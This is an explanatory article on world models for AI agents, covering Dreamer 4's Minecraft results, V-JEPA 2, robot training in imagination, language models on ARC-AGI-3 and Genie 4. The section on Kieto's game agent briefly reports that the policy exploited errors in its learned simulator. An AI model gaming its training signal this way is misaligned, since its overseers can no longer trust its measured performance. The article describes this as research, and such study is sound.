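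DreamerV3 handled over 150 tasks with one set of training settings. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a staged curriculum. To get a diamond, a player has to find or make a sequence of 12 items. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found one within 100 million steps. That many steps took about nine days on one GPU and would take about 58 days at the game's normal speed. Scientific American (2025) describes the nine days as continuous play and compares them with the 20 to 30 minutes an expert needs, a figure that leaves out the time the expert spent learning to play.

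### Dreamer 4

DreamerV3 learned Minecraft by playing it, but robot makers often can't let a half-trained robot experiment freely. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore used only a fixed dataset to train Dreamer 4. It contained 2,541 hours of human play, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions and a log of events such as mining iron ore. The agent did not play the real game until its final test.

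Its world model has two parts and 2 billion parameters. A tokenizer (400 million) compresses each video frame, and a dynamics model (1.6 billion) predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The dynamics model generates each frame by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Ordinary diffusion may need 64 passes through the network per frame, which is too slow for an agent to practice in. Hafner and colleagues trained the network to take larger steps by requiring one large step to end where two half-size steps would. This cut the passes to four, and the model generates 21 frames per second on one GPU, slightly faster than the game runs. The network also predicts the clean frame instead of the direction towards it, which reduces the small errors that build up in long rollouts.

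Training has three phases:

1. The tokenizer and the dynamics model learn from the recordings.
2. The system gains a policy, which learns to imitate the players, and a reward predictor. Both receive one of 20 tasks as input, such as "mine iron ore".
3. The policy practises on rollouts inside the world model, which no longer changes. Actions become more likely if they turn out better than expected and less likely if they turn out worse. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy.

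In the second phase, the dynamics model trains on an unfiltered sample of the recordings, while the policy imitates clips in which a player completes a task. Hafner and colleagues used different data for the two to avoid "optimistic generations". A model trained mostly on successes will predict success too readily, which would be a serious fault in a simulator meant to predict accidents.

In testing, each agent played 1,000 one-hour games, starting each in a new world with an empty inventory. The agent received a fixed list of 25 instructions, from chopping wood to mining diamonds. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained a given item.

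| Item | Dreamer 4 | World model with imitation | Gemma 3 with imitation | Imitation from scratch | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

OpenAI's VPT agent learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, labeled with actions that another network predicted. Gemma 3 is a Google model pretrained on text and images. The "world model with imitation" agent is Dreamer 4 before its third training phase.

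The world model's learned representations alone raise the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%. Practice in imagination then raises it to 29.0%, but makes little difference on easy items. The agent obtained a diamond, the result that made the headlines, in 0.7% of games.

Hafner and colleagues also stress that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. This comparison overstates the world model's contribution, because plain imitation on the same small dataset also did far better than VPT on most items. Much of the difference must come from the quality of the recordings and how the agents used them.

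The simulation is good but incomplete. A person who tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, could complete 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the simulation's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on videos of a robot arm, but they used it only to generate video, not to control a real robot.

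### Games in 2026

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tried a game with many more interacting parts, a battle arena in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The world model tracks 206 units with only 0.66 million parameters, and hand-written rules supply some routine events, such as the arrival of new units. The policy learned only from imagined episodes of 1,400 steps. If a model predicted each step correctly 99% of the time, almost every episode of that length would contain mistakes.

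Playing the "radiant" side of the map, Kieto's policy won 70.2% of 600 real games against the game's built-in opponent, but it won none playing the other side. The map heavily favours radiant, which wins every time the built-in opponent plays itself. The policy is therefore still weaker than that opponent, though better than an untrained policy, which won no games on either side.

Training in the simulation alone produced no wins at first. Longer imagined episodes and adjusted rewards raised the win rate to 33.7%, and a continuous loop with the real game raised it to 70.2%. In this loop, the policy played real games, the world model was retrained on them, and the version of the policy to keep was chosen by its results in real games. The last step mattered because the policy tended to exploit the model's errors. The project used about 46,000 real games, so Kieto does not claim sample efficiency.

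The policy's style of play also reflected what the model got right. The model reproduced towers and movement along the lanes fairly well, but it predicted only 17% of real stuns, and its heroes died 2.4 times less often than in the real game. The policy learned to win by applying pressure across the whole map and almost never fought as a group.

### Physical robots in 2026

Robot researchers have a stronger reason to use imagined practice. Many now start with a *vision-language-action model*, a policy network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. The model first learns by imitation. Stable methods for improving it further through trial and error need huge numbers of parallel attempts, which *WoVR+* (2026) calls impractical on real machines. An earlier system, DayDreamer, had already applied Dreamer's method to physical robots and kept updating its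 world model as the robot gathered experience, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. π0.5, a strong vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, reached 61.4%. Success on a task with a cup rose from 33% to 83%, but the robot still failed about half the time on a block-pushing task.

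World models can also make real practice more informative. In *Imagine-RL*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used one to predict what the robot would see and feel after a candidate action, and gave these predictions to the critic. They report that with only 100 real practice attempts, the average success rate was 23.6% higher than that of DSRL, a similar method whose critic lacks such predictions.

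The quality of the world model strongly affects how much a policy improves through practice in it. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares two world models, WorldSync and Ctrl-World, under the same training procedure. The policy trained with WorldSync improved on all four real tasks and finished 12 to 24 percentage points ahead of the one trained with Ctrl-World. The Ctrl-World policy stayed the same or got worse at packing a box and collecting pens. Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so a difference of 12 points is only three successes, but WorldSync led on all four tasks.

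*World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports the highest average success rate, 78.8% on four tasks that two or three robots perform together, compared with 65.0% for π0.5. Its system is a world-action model, which combines prediction and action, so the score doesn't isolate the benefit of imagined practice. The studies use different robots and tasks, so they can't be ranked by their percentages. Each covers only four tasks, and even the best systems fail in a fifth to a quarter of attempts.

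### Does imagined practice lead to general agents?

The best-supported argument for world models is sample efficiency, the ability to learn from less real experience. With 200 million frames per Atari game, a version of MuZero reached a median score of 731% of human level, while the best model-free agent in the comparison reached 431%. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 found diamonds after about 1,400 hours of play. VPT also found them after further training without a world model, but that took 194,000 hours of play on top of its video data. (DreamerV3 had an easier set of controls, with single commands for crafting.)

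These comparisons change several things at once. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a more controlled test on Ms. Pac-Man by giving MuZero's network a standard model-free objective and removing the search. The modified agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They suspect that the search gave MuZero a better training signal. If so, MuZero's advantage came from the model and the search together.

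The savings also depend on the model's errors staying small. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, a paper with LeCun as a co-author, prove a limit on the difference between a policy's imagined and real returns:

difference ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C × ε_dyn

Here ε_rew is the largest error in a predicted reward and ε_dyn the largest error in a predicted next state. With Dreamer's γ of 0.997, the first term multiplies reward errors by 333, so a bias of 0.01 per step can shift the return by 3.3. The factor C grows with the sensitivity of the dynamics, the reward and the policy to small changes in the state. The proof requires small differences between states to stay small, and this condition often fails in real accidents. For example, moving a cup at the edge of a table by a millimetre can make it fall. Even where the condition holds, the limit is typically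 about 65 times larger than the actual difference, so it is a poor guide to how much error a real robot can tolerate.

The evidence for transfer is weaker. DreamerV3 used the same settings for every task but was trained from scratch in each domain, so the learning method is general but the agents it produces are narrow. Hafner and colleagues name a single world model across domains as a goal for future work. Separate models are still common. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026), for example, which includes a policy trained in imagination on Atari Boxing, uses a different world model for each benchmark.

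Dreamer 4 offers a more hopeful result. Its developers trained a version on videos from all of Minecraft's dimensions but supplied the players' actions only for the Overworld, the ordinary dimension. In the other dimensions, which have different terrain and objects, the model's predictions still improved 76% to 80% as much as they do with a full set of action labels. However, the model was trained on videos of those dimensions, and an earlier version that wasn't did poorly. Those dimensions also differ from the Overworld much less than a kitchen does.

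The same experiments weaken the objection that world models need too much action-labelled data. With action labels for 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, Dreamer 4's world model got 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of image similarity and all of it on another. If this held for real video, a developer could train a model to learn most of the physics from ordinary footage and add a modest number of recordings from a particular robot. But the unlabelled videos came from the same game, with the same camera and controls, and the test measured image prediction rather than an agent's performance. The agent that found diamonds was trained with all the action labels and with event logs that marked successes, and few real-world videos come with either.

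The most attractive safety benefit is practice without real-world risk. But a policy changes as it practises and reaches situations the world model has never seen. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in these situations. World-VLA-Loop, a robot-training system, deals with this by feeding the updated policy's attempts back into the model, and Kieto's loop does much the same. So imagined practice reduces the risky experience an agent needs but usually doesn't eliminate it. Dreamer 4 avoided real experience during training, but it rarely obtained diamonds, which suggests that the lack of real experience limited its performance. A purely imagined spill is also only as realistic as the spills recorded in the training data.

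Agents have also done very well without an explicit world model. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar reached the top human level at the strategy games Dota 2 and StarCraft II by training at enormous scale in the games themselves. In Atari, MuZero's lead over model-free agents narrows when experience is plentiful. Its median score with 20 billion frames was 2,041% of human level, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, a model-free agent that used 37.5 billion. I think the case for imagined practice therefore depends mostly on how hard real practice is to get. It is strong for robots, where each attempt takes time and can break something, and much weaker for games and software, where an agent can easily practise in the real environment.

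## Predicting abstract states instead of pixels or words

Dreamer learns to reconstruct its camera images, so it spends effort on every visible detail, while MuZero keeps only what helps it predict rewards and good moves. Yann LeCun proposes a third approach in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper on how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals. In his design, the world model learns from video without rewards and predicts a compressed description of the next situation rather than the image itself. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is now trying to build this design.

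### LeCun's argument

LeCun rejects the term "artificial general intelligence" and speaks of human-level intelligence instead. His case that language models will not reach it has three premises:

1. Text leaves out most of what people learn from physical experience.
2. A system that produces one token (a word or part of a word) after another does not plan, and its mistakes accumulate.
3. No system can predict high-dimensional, continuous data such as video in full detail, so replacing the next word with the next pixel will not solve the problem.

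LeCun concludes that a human-level system needs a world model that learns mainly from sensory data and predicts abstract states, together with a planner that uses those predictions. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he also thinks language models are getting really good at writing code and will probably become even more useful.

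In support of the first premise, LeCun told a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* adds that a teenager can learn the basics of driving in about 20 hours, and that a cat can judge the path of a jumping mouse without being able to read. These examples show that an animal can understand physical objects without text, but they don't rule out that a machine could gain the same understanding from a very large amount of text, or from text and images together.

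The second premise is weaker. According to Financial Express, LeCun's objection is that errors grow exponentially as a language model adds tokens, which is the same p^k formula as for rollouts. If a model got 99.9% of tokens right and every mistake were fatal, it would complete a 10,000-token argument correctly about once in 22,000 attempts. But a language model can detect a wrong step and go back, and often several different words would work equally well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. That would be very hard to explain if errors only accumulated.

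The third premise rests on a real difference between text and video. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 10^473,000 possible values, too many to list a probability for each. Many details of an image are also unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, uses the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. If a pushed cup might fall left or right, the single picture with the lowest average squared error is a blur of both. LeCun was still making this case in September 2026, when he called pixel prediction a false problem at ECCV, a computer vision conference, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

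Generators such as Dreamer 4 avoid blurry predictions by producing one possible future at a time. The stronger objection to predicting pixels is therefore that it is wasteful, not that it is impossible. For example, a planner can predict where a cup will land without predicting the grain of the table.

### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. As charlieoneill11 (2022) explains in *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, a JEPA captures how two inputs depend on each other without generating one from the other. The two inputs can even be of different kinds, such as video and sound. V-JEPA 2, the video version that Assran and colleagues built at Meta, learns in these steps:

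1. The system takes a clip, such as a hand lifting a cup, and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels that each span two frames. It then hides some of the patches.
2. An encoder turns the visible patches into a *representation*, a set of numbers that describes them.
3. A second encoder turns the whole clip into a target representation.
4. A predictor receives the first representation and the positions of the hidden patches. It predicts the numbers that the second encoder produced for those patches.
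5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the prediction more accurate.

In symbols, with x for the visible part, y for the whole clip, E for the first encoder and Ē for the second, training minimises

loss = | predictor(E(x), hidden positions) − Ē(y) |

over the hidden patches.

This loss has the same loophole as Dreamer's. If both encoders gave every clip the same numbers, the loss would be zero but the representation would be useless. This failure is called *collapse*. Reconstructing images would counteract it, but a JEPA doesn't do that.

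V-JEPA 2 uses two devices against collapse. The first, a *stop-gradient*, makes training treat the target as fixed, so the loss never directly changes the second encoder. The second device updates that encoder as a moving average of the first:

new Ē = m × old Ē + (1 − m) × E

where m is slightly below 1. The second encoder therefore follows the first only slowly, and the two can't quickly settle on a trivial code together. A constant output would still give a loss of zero, however, so these devices discourage collapse without ruling it out mathematically.

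Assran and colleagues say that this training concentrates on the predictable parts of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, and ignores unpredictable details. That saves a lot of computation, but some of those details can be important. A child who runs out from behind a parked car is hard to predict, and a driver needs to represent her as soon as she appears. Whether a JEPA keeps such a detail depends on how much the detail helps predict other parts of the training videos.

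### Planning towards a picture of the goal

The model described so far fills in missing video but does not take actions as input. To make a world model, Assran and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a new predictor, which uses the current representation and a robot's action to predict the representation of the next frame. They call this version V-JEPA 2-AC.

A planner can use such a model without a reward function. Someone supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as the cup standing on the shelf, and the encoder turns it into a goal representation. The planner then looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

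distance = | predicted final representation − goal representation |

The rest is ordinary model-predictive control, with distance to the goal in place of expected reward.

A new task needs only a new photograph, which is much easier than designing a reward or collecting demonstrations. But a photograph shows only the end of the task. If the cup is opaque, a robot that spills half the water on the way can still match the picture. The distance to the goal can also be a poor guide for planning. To reach a cup behind a jug, the arm may first have to move away from it, which can make the current image look less like the goal. Intermediate pictures help with this problem, and Assran and colleagues gave their robots such sub-goals, but in those cases a person had already done part of the planning.

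Errors also compound in LeCun's design, because V-JEPA 2-AC builds each predicted frame on the previous one, much as a language model does with tokens. Replanning from new images limits the effect of these errors on the robot, but a language model that acts in an environment and reads the results can correct its course in the same way.

### V-JEPA 2 on video and on robots

V-JEPA 2 learned from a million still images and 22 million videos totaling more than a million hours, including YouTube tutorials and clips of people handling objects. Its largest encoder has about a billion parameters. With a small classifier on top, the frozen encoder identified 77.3% of the actions in Something-Something v2, a test of motion understanding. In a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen video would do next, the model scored 39.7% when allowed five guesses, a 44% relative improvement on the best earlier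 system.

Increasing the number of training videos from 2 million to 22 million raised average accuracy on six classification tests by only 1.0 percentage point. A larger encoder added 1.5 points, and longer training added 0.8. Higher resolution and longer clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points, for an average of 88.2%.

These figures complicate LeCun's comparison between chatbots and children. A four-year-old who is awake for 11 hours a day has seen about 16,000 hours of the world. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than sixty times as many hours of video and is still far less competent than a four-year-old, so the child's advantage can't come from hours of viewing alone. Children also touch things, choose where to look and find out what their own actions do. The model's video also wasn't a neutral sample of the world, because Assran and colleagues filtered the largest source to resemble the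 training sets of several tests they later used, though they kept the test videos themselves out.

The robot result is more impressive. The action-conditioned predictor has 300 million parameters and learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video. The recordings included the arm's movements but no task labels or rewards. Assran and colleagues ran the system on Franka robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Using a single camera, the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects without training on those tasks.

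This is better evidence than Dreamer 4's that a small labelled sample can be enough when added to ordinary video, because the videos came from the internet instead of one game and the model was tested on real robots in new rooms. However, the tasks were simple, such as grasping an object in front of a fixed camera, which is much easier than working in a kitchen.

Predicting representations should also reduce the computation needed for planning. Assran and colleagues note that earlier systems that planned with generated video achieved limited results on robots, and they suspect that the computation needed to generate video discouraged proper tests of planning. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans of ten frames each. At Dreamer 4's speed on one GPU, generating the 1,000 frames one after another would take about 48 seconds, which is too long for a practical robot to wait before each movement.

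### What AMI Labs is building

AMI Labs, which has raised about a billion dollars, builds on JEPA. According to The News International, the company wants to build action-conditioned world models that ignore unpredictable noise in sensor data. It eventually wants a "universal world model" that could be the basis of a general intelligent system. The company also promises persistent memory and says its systems will be controllable and safe. Its first partners include Nabla, a digital health company.

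AMI's results may take a while. Chief executive Alexandre LeBrun says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the project "starts with fundamental research" and, unlike a typical AI start-up, can't release a product in three months. LeCun gave no date for the first model when the company announced its funding. In July 2026, AMI's Pascale Fung argued at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*.

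The most recent research seems mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the JEPA training target but also showed that current models remain brittle. A theoretical advantage is worth much less if the models fail when conditions change slightly, because LeCun wants a world model mainly to cope with new conditions.

### Language models kept improving

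In 2025, LeCun could point to clear failures in vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Scientific American cites a benchmark paper from that year in which these models were close to random at distinguishing motion trajectories. Such models have since improved rapidly at tasks that seem to need a world model, including controlling robots.

RoboDojo is a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-arm robot from camera images. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for the previous version and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 also did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. The company showed the model controlling physical robots to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube, and says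 the model can handle robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on.

thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes an Anthropic employee saying that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods given more computation eventually beat designs built on human insight. If it applies to robotics, researchers won't need a special architecture for physical understanding.

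These are a company's claims about its own product, and a developer's video shows the attempts the developer chose. Fable 5.2 also takes in images, so its success doesn't contradict LeCun's premise about text. LeCun could reply that the visual data made the difference. That would support his view that sensory data matters, but not JEPA, because developers could add such data to the systems he calls a dead end. Kanazawa expects the two approaches to combine, with a language model as the interface and an underlying world model supplying memory of space and time. Assran and colleagues have already taken a step in this direction by connecting V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model. The combination scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos.

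### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released a more direct test called ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games designed by people. The games come with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, 2026). The player has to experiment to learn what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and carry that knowledge into harder levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities under test, one of which is turning observations into a general model that can predict future states. That is close to the definition of a world model, and the player has to build it while playing.

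The scoring favours players who understand the game over those who try everything. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. Later levels count more, and thinking between actions does not lower the score. The total score is therefore not the share of games solved. An agent would score about 63% if it solved every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on levels worth 63% of the total weight and failed the rest.

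People solved all the environments. The best AI score at the launch was 0.37%, or 0.50% after ARC Prize rescored the results. The scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, as rescored | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
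| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the perfect score in November, along with users' complaints about the model's failures.

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets every model carry forward the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher with the Provider Adapter. When the software discards an agent's reasoning, the agent has to work out again any rules its notes left out. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from memory rather than an inability to infer rules.

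This partly supports LeCun, who has long complained that language models lack persistent memory. But the remedy was two general software settings, which OpenAI says also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, considers such settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He rules out software made for these particular games. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

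ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. Claude Opus 5 had translated some tasks into algebra, including equations for reflections. A line of shorthand that records the position of every piece is an abstract state written in tokens, so a system can predict words and abstract states at the same time, though LeCun's argument treats them as alternatives. These models built a model of the game and planned with it while producing one token after another, which contradicts the second premise fairly directly.

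The ARC-AGI-3 games may be less novel to recent models than they appear. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved over its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below the older Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on this genre of puzzle, though the test can't establish what data Anthropic used.

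### From puzzle games to physical objects

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would be little evidence of physical understanding, because the games wait for the player's next move and a few symbolic rules can describe how they work. Nobody can write such a short list of rules for a wet cup in a moving hand, where small differences in grip and friction change the result and the camera can't see the water. The first and third premises are about situations like this, so skill at puzzle games doesn't refute them.

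The scores do undermine the broader claim that language models can't work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. That claim looked strong in March 2026, when every frontier model scored below 1%, but was very hard to defend by September.

For physical tasks, the comparison is still open. V-JEPA 2-AC controlled real arms in unfamiliar laboratories after training on 62 hours of robot data. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% with a simulated robot, and only Anthropic knows what data it was trained on, so the two results can't be ranked against each other. V-JEPA 2 shows that a robot can plan simple movements without predicting pixels or words, but Fable 5.2's score makes it doubtful that a robot has to plan that way.

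## Generated video and 3D environments as simulators

Google DeepMind and NVIDIA are both building world models that predict pixels, which LeCun considers a waste of effort. A single model can generate streets, kitchens and ski slopes without a programmer building each one. A robot or a self-driving car could practise in places that would be expensive or dangerous to reproduce. This practice only helps if the generated places behave like real ones, which is much harder to check than whether they look real.

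### From past frames to the next one

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 starts from a text description of a world. As Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, explain, it then creates the world frame by frame from that description and the user's actions, while taking into account everything generated so far:

next frame ~ p(frame | description, earlier frames, actions)

The model adds the new frame to the history, takes in the next key press and generates another frame. At 24 frames per second, it has about 42 milliseconds per frame. Each step of this rollout is a full picture that a person or an agent can look at before choosing the next action.

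Few recordings pair video with actions, so the first Genie model inferred the actions from unlabelled video. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained one network to summarise the change between two frames as one of eight codes, and another to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because eight codes can't describe a whole picture, they came to stand for recurring changes such as moving right or jumping. A player could then control the video with one button per code.

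Memory is the other difficulty. Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft from 2024, generated each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024) noticed that whenever he looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost his location and generated a new world. A frame of sky contains no information about the trees below, so the model had to generate new ones.

Genie 3's visual memory goes back about a minute, or 1,440 frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that generating a world frame by frame is generally harder than generating a whole video at once, because errors compound. By the p^k formula, a 90% chance of a minute without mistakes requires each frame to be right 99.993% of the time.

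### Storing the scene instead

World Labs' Marble, released in November 2025, avoids the memory problem by producing a fixed 3D scene from text, images, video or a rough 3D layout. Users can download the scene, and one of the formats is a set of *Gaussian splats*, which are many small, blurry coloured blobs, each with its own position, size and transparency. Ordinary graphics software shows the scene from a new angle by projecting the blobs onto the screen. A cup on a table is still there when the camera turns back to it, however long it was out of view.

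But a set of blobs contains no rule for what happens if a robot pushes the cup. To simulate that, a developer has to export the scene as solid surfaces, load it into a physics engine, and supply the cup's weight and friction. By the definition used here, Marble's output describes a state, and the physics engine supplies the transition function. Google's *Project Genie* similarly contrasts Genie 3 with "static 3D snapshots". Genie 3 can show the cup falling, but nothing guarantees that the cup will keep its shape or fall at the right speed.

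A stored scene is also easier to inspect. An engineer can measure the width of a doorway in Marble's output, whereas in Genie the doorway exists only in the frames, and its width may change between them. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* puts the price of AMD's deal for World Labs, which makes Marble, at $8.2 billion.

### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced Genie 3's successor on 27 October 2026. The table compares the two.

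| | Genie 3 (August 2025) | Genie 4 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 720p | Not listed on the product page |
| Frames per second | 24 (20–24 in the public version) | Not listed on the product page |
| Consistency | About one minute of visual memory | Up to two minutes, according to press reports |
| Length of interaction | A few minutes | A few minutes |
| Actions | Movement, plus text that changes the weather or adds objects | Keyboard controls, plus text that changes the weather, camera, people or objects |
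| Sound | None | Background sound and speech |

Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, says two minutes is double Genie 3's limit. A one-minute limit matches Genie 3's visual memory and the 60-second sessions that 9to5Google reports for its public version. But Parker-Holder and Fruchter also said Genie 3's worlds remained "largely consistent for several minutes", so the improvement depends on what counts as consistent.

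The stated limits have changed little since Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* says that details and objects can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complex text edits, or as the user moves around. It also says that interactions between several independent agents are still a research problem, that simulations of real locations are not perfectly accurate, and that text is often legible only if the user includes it in the description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed these three limits for Genie 3 too, and added that an agent could perform only a limited range of actions directly, since many changes came from typed instructions rather than the agent's own actions.

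In Google DeepMind's robotics experiment with Genie 4, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. If a caption describes the robot picking up a cup, the video may show a successful grasp because the caption specified one. To test a grasp, the simulator would need to take the robot's motor commands as input and let the cup slip when the grip was too weak.

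Genie 4 also relies on Gemini for longer sequences of events. Gemini 3.8 Flash divides a request into steps, monitors the generated scene and, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), checks whether each step is complete. This should make the order of events more sensible, but it doesn't make collisions more accurate.

### What Hassabis expects from them

Demis Hassabis wrote in a May 2025 essay, *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, that he wanted to turn Gemini into a world model that could plan and imagine new experiences by simulating parts of the world. He compared this to what the brain does and described it as a critical step towards more general AI. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he said that language models had learned more about the world from text than he had expected. But he thought that much of how things move and fit together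 in space is hard to put into words, and that a system that can generate realistic worlds must have captured some of it.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter, at his company, argue more practically that world models are a key stepping stone to artificial general intelligence because they can supply an unlimited range of environments for training agents. They tried this with SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D worlds. SIMA received a goal and sent movement commands to Genie 3, which generated the results without receiving the goal. They showed examples of SIMA reaching its goals but gave no success rate.

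These are separate arguments, because an agent could benefit from practising in Genie even if Genie understood very little, as long as its worlds behaved correctly. The argument in Hassabis's essay also requires the ability to simulate to become part of the general system. So far, much of the help has gone from the general model to the simulator, since Gemini supplies the reasoning that keeps Genie 4's worlds coherent. That doesn't refute his view, but it means Genie 4's success is weak evidence that generating worlds makes a system more intelligent.

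In the same podcast, Hassabis said that generated physics looks realistic at a casual glance but isn't yet accurate enough for robotics. DeepMind was therefore building tests from simple school experiments, such as rolling balls down tracks.

### Do the models learn physical laws?

In an early controlled test, Kang, Yue and colleagues (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024) trained video generators from scratch on up to three million simulated clips of simple shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or fell under gravity. Because they knew the exact laws, they could compare the speed of each generated ball with the correct speed.

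The generators were very accurate for speeds and sizes within the range of the training clips. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times larger or more, and neither more data nor a larger network fixed this. In one experiment, the training clips contained only fast balls, some moving left and some moving right. When given a slow ball moving right, the generator sometimes made it reverse and move left, which no law of motion produces. Kang and colleagues concluded that the generators were imitating the most similar training clips instead of applying a general rule.

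The networks did better on new combinations of familiar objects. The researchers built scenes from several types of object and kept some combinations out of training. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that people judged physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. Varied data can therefore make a generator much more physically accurate, provided each new situation is made of familiar parts. These networks were small by current standards and trained only on simple shapes, so the results don't establish what a model trained on internet video can learn.

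Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested larger generators on real events in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, contains 66 scenarios involving solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. They filmed each scenario twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a text description, and must produce the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. Two recordings of the same event differ slightly, so the researchers set 100% as the score for matching the real video as closely as a second recording does.

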